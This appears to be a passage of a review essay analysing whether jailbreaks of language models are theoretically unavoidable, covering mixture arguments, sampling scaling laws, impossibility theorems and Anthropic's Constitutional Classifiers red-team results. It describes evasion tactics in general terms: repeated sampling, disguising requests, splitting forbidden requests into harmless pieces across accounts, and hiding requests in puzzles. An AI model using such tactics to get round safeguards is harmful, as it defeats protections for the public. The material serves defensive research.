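If a string raises a component from one in a billion to even odds, that component must be 500 million times as likely to write the string as the model as a whole is. No villain in the training text used one particular jumbled string that disproportionately often. A network could still assign such a ratio by accident, because these strings almost never occur in training and errors about them barely affect the training loss. The model could then still be formally described as a mixture, but the "evidence" would come from the network's errors, which is similar to how Marks and colleagues explain such strings.

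An optimized string, like a heading that names the villain as the speaker, can be much shorter than the length estimated from β, so a limit on prompt length might not block it.

### Harmful answers that remain possible

Su and colleagues also present a theorem titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable". They divide each prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, such as "Tell me how to". The attacker can change only the query, which includes any added gibberish. Each output is a whole passage that is either harmful or safe.

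Their argument begins with training coverage. They assume that the training text includes prompts about harmful concepts, and that the model also gives sensible answers to understandable prompts that never occurred there, such as "Who is James Bond" followed by random symbols. A theorem about pre-training then limits how far the model's answers to harmful training prompts differ, on average, from the answers in the world it learned from:

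average distance ≤ (training error + g) / s

The distance runs from 0 to 1, s is the share of training prompts about harmful concepts, and g accounts for the difference between the training sample and new prompts.

Su and colleagues estimate that g is below 1, but they don't extend the calculation to harmful prompts. With a billion parameters and 10 billion distinct prompts, their formula gives a g of about 0.22. They cite a figure of 0.2% for the share of harmful documents in Llama 2's training data. Even with no training error, the limit on the distance would then be 0.22/0.002 = 110, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. They argue that 0.2% is far too low, but the harmful share s would have to be above 22% for the limit to fall below 1. We have good reason to believe that models learn harmful text, but that reason comes from observing the models, not from this bound.

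The jailbreak theorem makes two further assumptions. Post-training leaves harmful answers with a positive probability, which is plausible for any network that ends in a softmax. And by changing the query, the attacker can move the model's output distribution a certain distance toward harmful answers. An attack counts as successful if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a chosen threshold. The theorem then puts the chance that the attacker can succeed at

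at least 1 − R · (1 − Φ(a))

Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve below a. The value of a rises with the distance the attacker can cover and with the number of possible harmful answers relative to safe ones. R measures how densely post-training packs models into the region too safe for the attacker to escape, compared with spreading them evenly over all possible output distributions. The chance is over the models that training might produce, not over random prompts.

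If Φ(a) is 0.999 and R is 10, at least 99% of the models are vulnerable. If R is 1,000, the guarantee falls to zero. Post-training is meant to make R large, and nobody has measured R for a deployed model. A skeptic would also dispute much of what the distance assumption allows the attacker to do. The theorem therefore explains why jailbreaks are likely when post-training has only moderately concentrated a model on safe answers, but it doesn't show that they are unavoidable. Su and colleagues add that it may not cover conversations with several turns.

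Their remedy illustrates how much a model's safety depends on training. They changed the KL penalty so that, for a harmful prompt, it compares the new model's answer with the answer the original model gives when the prompt includes an added instruction to follow ethical standards. That instruction makes safe answers more likely. Averaged over direct requests and ten kinds of attack, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42% to 37% on one set of requests and from 28% to 21% on another.

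### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also send the same prompt many times and wait for one bad answer. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes how quickly this succeeds. Let P be the probability that one answer in a given context is safe. The chance that k independent answers are all safe is Pᵏ, and the attacker's chance of failure is the average of Pᵏ over all contexts.

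For large k, only the safest contexts matter. Let p̂ be the highest value that P approaches in any context. Halder and colleagues assume that the share of contexts in which P is at least p̂(1 − t) is about c · t^ν when t is small. They prove that the chance of failure is then roughly

c · Γ(ν + 1) · p̂ᵏ · k^(−ν)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If some contexts are almost perfectly safe, p̂ is 1 and the chance of failure shrinks as a power of k. If even the safest context has a fixed chance of a bad answer, p̂ is below 1 and the chance of failure shrinks exponentially. The table shows an example of each, with P spread evenly between zero and p̂.

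| Attempts | Chance that all answers are safe, p̂ = 1 | Chance that all answers are safe, p̂ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 10 | 9% | 3% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.00003% |

This result doesn't require a mixture. It applies even to the constant-rate model, which writes one bad sentence in a million whatever the prompt. Exponential decline can be slow, and for this model the chance of failing to elicit a bad sentence halves only every 693,000 attempts. The power law describes an average over many contexts, and in any single context with a fixed chance of a bad answer, the chance of failure declines exponentially.

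Halder and colleagues use a model from physics, the spin glass, to explain why an attack might change p̂. A spin glass is a material whose atoms act like small magnets, each pointing up or down and influencing the others in random ways. In their version, an answer is a string of tokens, each +1 or −1, and the prompt sets the random influences between them. At low temperatures, most of the probability gathers in clusters of similar strings, one of which is labeled unsafe. Text that an attacker adds to the prompt acts as a magnetic field that pulls every token toward the center of that cluster.

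A weak field changes only the clusters' weights, much as a prompt reweights the components of a mixture, and the chance of failure declines as a power law. A strong field changes what the model can write by replacing the clusters with a single ordered state around the unsafe cluster, and the chance of failure then declines exponentially. So this account still partly relies on a mixture, at least when the field is weak.

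Real language is far more complicated than strings of +1 and −1, so the magnet illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence for it. Halder and colleagues found both kinds of curve in models with public weights, but didn't examine the effect of additional defenses. For example, a provider that blocks an account after ten suspicious requests would limit the attacker to the top rows of the table.

### Unprovable statements about prompts

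Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the broadest claim. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, whatever the design of the AI system. Vassilev published the argument in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. In a news release the following month, NIST said one implication is that "there will always be a way to prompt an AI system to disregard ...".

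The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in a form due to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It takes a prompt x from the set that a policy blocks and considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". It then proceeds as follows:

1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
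2. Imagine a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which it finds a proof of the statement.
3. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If the code takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits, far fewer than n.
4. If the program ever output an x, it would be a short program that outputs x, and the statement it had just proved would be false. So no such proof exists for any blocked prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many.

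This result about proofs is sound if the checker accepts only correct ones. But the unprovable statement is about how irregular a string is, not whether it is harmful or what a model does with it. The string is also a prompt that the policy already blocks, and it stays blocked even if no one can prove that it is irregular. Vassilev moves from the unprovable statement to prompts that evade the policy and produce harmful output without a step that connects them.

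The missing step can't be proved for every system. For example, a system that blocks every prompt blocks infinitely many of them, so the theorem applies to it, yet it never produces anything harmful. The same is true of a more useful system that gives prewritten answers to a thousand approved questions and blocks everything else.

Vassilev also gives a version for limited context windows. One branch of that proof covers the case in which the statement is false of every blocked prompt, but a checker that doesn't verify a false statement hasn't missed a truth. A limited window also allows only finitely many prompts, so in principle a table could list which ones to block. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and Vassilev rightly points out that nobody could test them all. That is a good reason for his practical advice to keep searching for new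 attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover when one fails.

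## Safeguards that act outside the model's output distribution

Wolf and colleagues proved their theorems about prompt length for samples from one model with fixed weights, and they recommend research on methods that control a model while it runs. A company that runs a chatbot can also put other programs between the model and the user. Such a program is an external safeguard if it can block or replace the model's text and its own output isn't sampled from that model. How much it helps depends on what it can do when every answer the model generates is bad.

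### Choosing the best of several answers

A simple method is to generate k answers to the same prompt and send the user the one with the highest behavior score. By Theorem 4, under the conditions of Theorem 1, a prompt only (ln k)/β sentences longer than the one in Theorem 1 still brings the expected score below γ + ε. For the component with a weight of one in a billion, with β at 5 and ε at 0.1, choosing the best of 100 answers raises the prompt length from 4.9 sentences to 5.8, and choosing the best of a million raises it to 7.6.

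The increase is small because the selection fails whenever all k answers come from the ill-behaved component, which happens with probability w(x)ᵏ, where w(x) is that component's posterior weight. With 100 answers, this probability is 37% at a weight of 99%, and 99% at a weight of 99.99%. To raise the weight from 99% to 99.99%, the attacker has to multiply the component's odds by about 100, which takes 4.6 nats of evidence, or about one sentence.

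However, the proof treats the best of k answers from the ill-behaved component as if it were an ordinary answer from that component. Suppose the component writes a bad sentence (−1) 90% of the time and a good one (+1) 10% of the time, whatever the prompt. Its expected score is −0.8, as Theorem 1 allows. But the chance that 100 of its answers are all bad is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, so no prompt can bring the selected answer's expected score near −0.8. Theorem 4 still holds if the component never writes a sentence that scores above γ. Selection is therefore a much stronger defense against a character who behaves well one time in ten than against one who never does. In practice another model has to estimate the scores, and it can pick the wrong answer.

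### Rejecting every answer

The selection method always returns something the model wrote. A small change removes this limitation: if even the best answer scores below some threshold, the system sends a fixed refusal instead. A bad answer then reaches the user only if the model writes it and the filter misses it:

P(bad answer reaches user) = P(model writes a bad answer) × P(filter misses it)

A long prompt can push the first factor toward 1, but Theorem 1 doesn't cover the second. If the filter misses at most 1% of bad answers for any prompt, no prompt can raise the product above 1%. The system then resembles the constant-rate model, which has no ill-behaved component with a fixed weight.

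The 1% miss rate has to hold even for prompts written to fool the filter, which is demanding. An attacker can also try more than once. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one bad answer gets through in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Share of bad answers missed | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 69 |
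| 0.1% | 10% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 6,900 |

Account limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. If a filter misses 1% of harmful answers and the provider closes an account after ten blocked answers, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer before losing the account. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 63%, so the defense also depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

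Real filters probably don't make independent errors. A filter might catch most styles of attack every time and miss one style every time. Repeating a failed attack would then be useless, but someone who tried many styles would eventually find the one that works and could reuse it for other requests. Researchers call such a strategy a universal jailbreak if it works on the large majority of forbidden questions in a field.

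### Evidence that also exposes the attack

If the model really is a mixture, the evidence that brings out an ill-behaved character also makes the prompt easier to detect. A short argument that Wolf and colleagues don't use gives a bound. Suppose an input filter blocks every prompt x for which P₋(x)/P₊(x) is at least R. This ratio averages at most 1 over text from the well-behaved component P₊, so the filter blocks at most 1/R of that text, or one in a million if R is one million. With that R, a prompt that passes multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by less than a million, so a component that starts with a weight of one in a billion stays below 0.1%.

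Nobody can calculate this ratio for a real chatbot, and users don't write like the well-behaved component. For example, a crime novelist's draft may look much like a villain's writing. Still, the argument suggests that piling up obvious evidence of bad character is a poor way to get past a good filter, and that successful attacks will tend to look harmless. The largest published tests of filters fit this.

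### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter system built at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and block. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with buying restricted chemicals. A language model trained only to be helpful writes questions and answers for each category. Other steps translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks.

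Sharma and colleagues then trained two language models as classifiers on the results and on harmless text. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic tested a prototype by red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports described a strategy that got answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. But the prototype refused about 44% of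 ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

None of the successful attacks used many-shot demonstrations. The most successful participants mostly reworded questions until they looked harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to match the grader's list of expected facts. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. One report first looked like a complete success, but it resulted from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response.

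To find out how much each part contributed, they ran a random sample of the participants' prompts through different versions of the system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model trained only to be helpful and 14% on one with safety training. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers are low partly because participants had already softened their questions to get past the classifiers, so the comparison may understate how much safety training helps against blunter requests.

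An improved version added far fewer refusals. In a test described in Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 10,000 machine-made jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4% of the time against the guarded one. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Running the system took 23.7% more computing power.

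The 4.4% is an average over a fixed list of attacks, but human attackers can adapt to the defenses. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version that guarded eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and repair any weakness it found.

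### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless material, or have the model phrase its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. These tricks can also make the model less capable. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 49% and 32% under two such attacks. A filter that forces attackers to use these tricks therefore makes the answers they get less useful, though the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better trick might reduce the model's capability less.

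The remedy is an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It took more compute to run, so a smaller classifier was added to check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In the final version, the first check is done by a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations.

Cunningham and colleagues paid attackers to try to make each design answer eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answers.

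| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures | Attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

About 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version produced one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. The design clearly saves a lot of computation, but the gain in robustness is less certain because serious failures are so rare. At the 2025 design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that exchange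 classifiers in general improve robustness. However, changes to the rewards and questions between tests complicate even that comparison.

The improvement in refusals also looks smaller in the table than in the paper's summary, which compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design refused only 0.073% of ordinary queries, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly fewer than the final one.

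False refusals limit how strictly a provider can treat accounts. At a false refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 20,000 harmless queries triggers ten refusals on average. A rule that closes accounts after ten refusals would eventually shut out heavy users who have done nothing wrong. Chemistry students would probably be affected first, since Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more on questions about chemistry.

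Almost all of these numbers come from Anthropic, which built the filters. Outsiders carried out most of the attacks, but Anthropic chose the questions and the grading method. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research organization FAR.AI for testing versions of the system, but don't report their results separately. They do disclose that experts working outside the reward program used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence. Participants in the reward program had found none for that version, so their failure to find one is limited evidence about the most capable attackers.

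### How far outside the model a filter is

A limit on prompt length is outside the model, because nothing a user writes can change it. A classifier that is a language model is more vulnerable, because its decision depends on text that the attacker wrote or got the chatbot to write. The attacker can look for text that changes the decision, just as they can with the chatbot. They can influence an output classifier only through the chatbot's answer, whereas an exchange classifier also reads their prompt.

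Contrary to that reasoning, the tests suggest that the exchange classifier was harder to fool. With access to the prompt, it can recognize a disguised answer, and this seems to have mattered more than the additional exposure.

The linear probe is closest to the model, since it works from the model's activations, a, at each token:

score = w · a + b

Here w and b are numbers learned in training. The system averages the scores over neighboring tokens so a single odd token doesn't block an answer. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already calculated the activations. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

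An attack that changes the model's activations also changes the input to a probe that reads them. Even so, the probe and a separate classifier agreed less in how they ranked jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone. Lower agreement matters because two checks that each miss 10% of attacks together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks.

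Because the probe runs first, an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the larger classifier, so the system can't catch anything that the probe misses. In a month of trials on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

### Changing the network while it runs

Developers can also steer the model from inside the network. A model that always runs with the same steering vector is another fixed model. If its output distribution still contains an ill-behaved component that meets the conditions of Theorem 1, the theorem applies to it, with new values of α and β.

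Stronger steering improves behavior but makes the model less useful. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Representation Engineering* (2024), by Wolf and colleagues, finds that, under its assumptions, alignment improves in proportion to the size of the steering vector, while helpfulness falls with the square of that size. If a vector of size 1 raised alignment by 10 points and lowered helpfulness by 1, a vector of size 5 would raise alignment by 50 and lower helpfulness by 25. A little steering can therefore be worthwhile, but a developer can't keep increasing it to counter longer attacks.

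If steering works like a change of prior, as in the belief-dynamics model, it subtracts a fixed number of nats from an unwanted character's log-odds, which enough evidence in the prompt can offset. A hard cap would instead keep the log-odds at or below a set value, whatever the prompt. The table compares the two methods for a character with a weight of one in a billion and a prompt that adds 5 nats per sentence. Steering subtracts 10 nats, and the cap is set at −4.6.

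| Sentences in the prompt | Character's weight, no intervention | With steering | With a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 0.002% | 1% |
| 6 | 99.99% | 33% | 1% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 99.99% | 1% |

Steering protects better against the four-sentence prompt, but it only delays the attack by two sentences. With the cap, the character's weight never exceeds 1%.

No one knows how to build exactly this cap, because a network has no setting that directly controls a character's log-odds. Activation capping limits activations along only one direction, so the same behavior might still arise through other directions, or through later layers that transform the capped activations. Experiments therefore have to test whether a cap inside the network limits behavior after every prompt. A cap strict enough to do so could also damage ordinary answers.

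### What theorems about filters rule out

Several theorems set limits on filters themselves, but they define a filter's task in different ways.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that judging an answer by its meaning is undecidable in general, so no program can judge every possible text correctly. This is because language models can follow instructions and write programs, and no general method can work out what every program will do. Their argument still allows for a filter that blocks every bad answer along with some harmless ones, for example by rejecting anything it can't interpret.

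The other argument, which may matter more in practice, is that an attacker can ask for pieces that are each permissible and assemble the forbidden answer from them. A filter that checks each exchange separately would pass all the pieces, even if it applied its standard without error. To notice the pattern, a provider would have to look at an account's requests over time, and an attacker could then split the pieces among several accounts.

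In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, under common cryptographic assumptions, no efficient prompt filter works for every language model. For some models, an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that such a filter can't distinguish from harmless ones. Roughly, the attacker hides the request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve and the filter doesn't. They also describe a setting in which filtering outputs is computationally intractable.

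The theorem shows that such models can exist, not that today's chatbots are among them. The tension it identifies is still real, because companies want filters to be much cheaper to run than the models they guard. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't guarantee safety. A probe examines the model's activations after the model has begun to work on the request, so the theorem about prompt filters doesn't directly apply to it, though this doesn't prove that a probe would catch the attack.

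Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a wrapper, D, that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. A function f measures how unsafe the model's response to a prompt is, and prompts with f(x) below a threshold τ count as safe. They prove that no wrapper can have all of these properties:

- continuity: similar prompts lead to similar rewritten prompts
- utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe prompt
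- completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt

The proof also assumes that f is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it isn't split into separate parts. For example, let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 isn't below the threshold.

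The failure in this example is tiny. The wrapper D(x) = min(x, 0.5) leaves all safe prompts unchanged and never lets the unsafety exceed 0.5, so a developer could set the threshold slightly lower than necessary. Bhatt and colleagues prove a stronger theorem in which a whole region of prompts stays strictly unsafe. It requires the unsafety to rise faster near the boundary than the wrapper can reduce it, which isn't true in this example.

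A filter that can refuse avoids the problem because it is discontinuous. In the example, it would leave every number below 0.5 unchanged and replace the rest with 0, which stands for a fixed refusal. Bhatt and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover discontinuous defenses (such as blocklists and discrete classifiers), output filters, ensembles, human review, or systems that may reject a prompt. That excludes Constitutional Classifiers, even though the paper's introduction lists input classifiers among the defenses with the structure it analyzes.

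Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which doesn't need continuity. In that version, a wrapper that makes every prompt safe must send at least two different prompts to the same result. This is hardly a drawback for a filter, which is meant to give the same refusal to many different harmful requests. They verified their theory with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The check shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not whether real prompts and defenses satisfy those assumptions.

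### The same weights with different safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI both check traffic in stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to determine whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and runs a more compute-intensive check only if it does. Anthropic's first stage checks for harmful exchanges directly. A topic classifier sends most legitimate biology questions to the second check, and it can miss a harmful request disguised so that it doesn't look like biology.

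Because these safeguards are separate from the weights, a provider can change them without retraining the model. It can also offer the same model with a strict filter to the public and a looser one to researchers whose identity it has verified. Two users could then get very different answers from identical weights, and an evaluator who tested one version would learn little about the other. Safety would depend partly on how carefully the provider verifies people and protects their accounts.

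None of these safeguards can be enforced once the weights are released. Someone who downloads the model can run it without the classifiers, the probe or the steering vector, and no provider is there to count failed attempts or close an account. The only remaining protection is whatever training put into the weights or kept out of them. If a prompt elicits an ill-behaved component, nothing blocks its output, which is the situation Theorem 1 describes.
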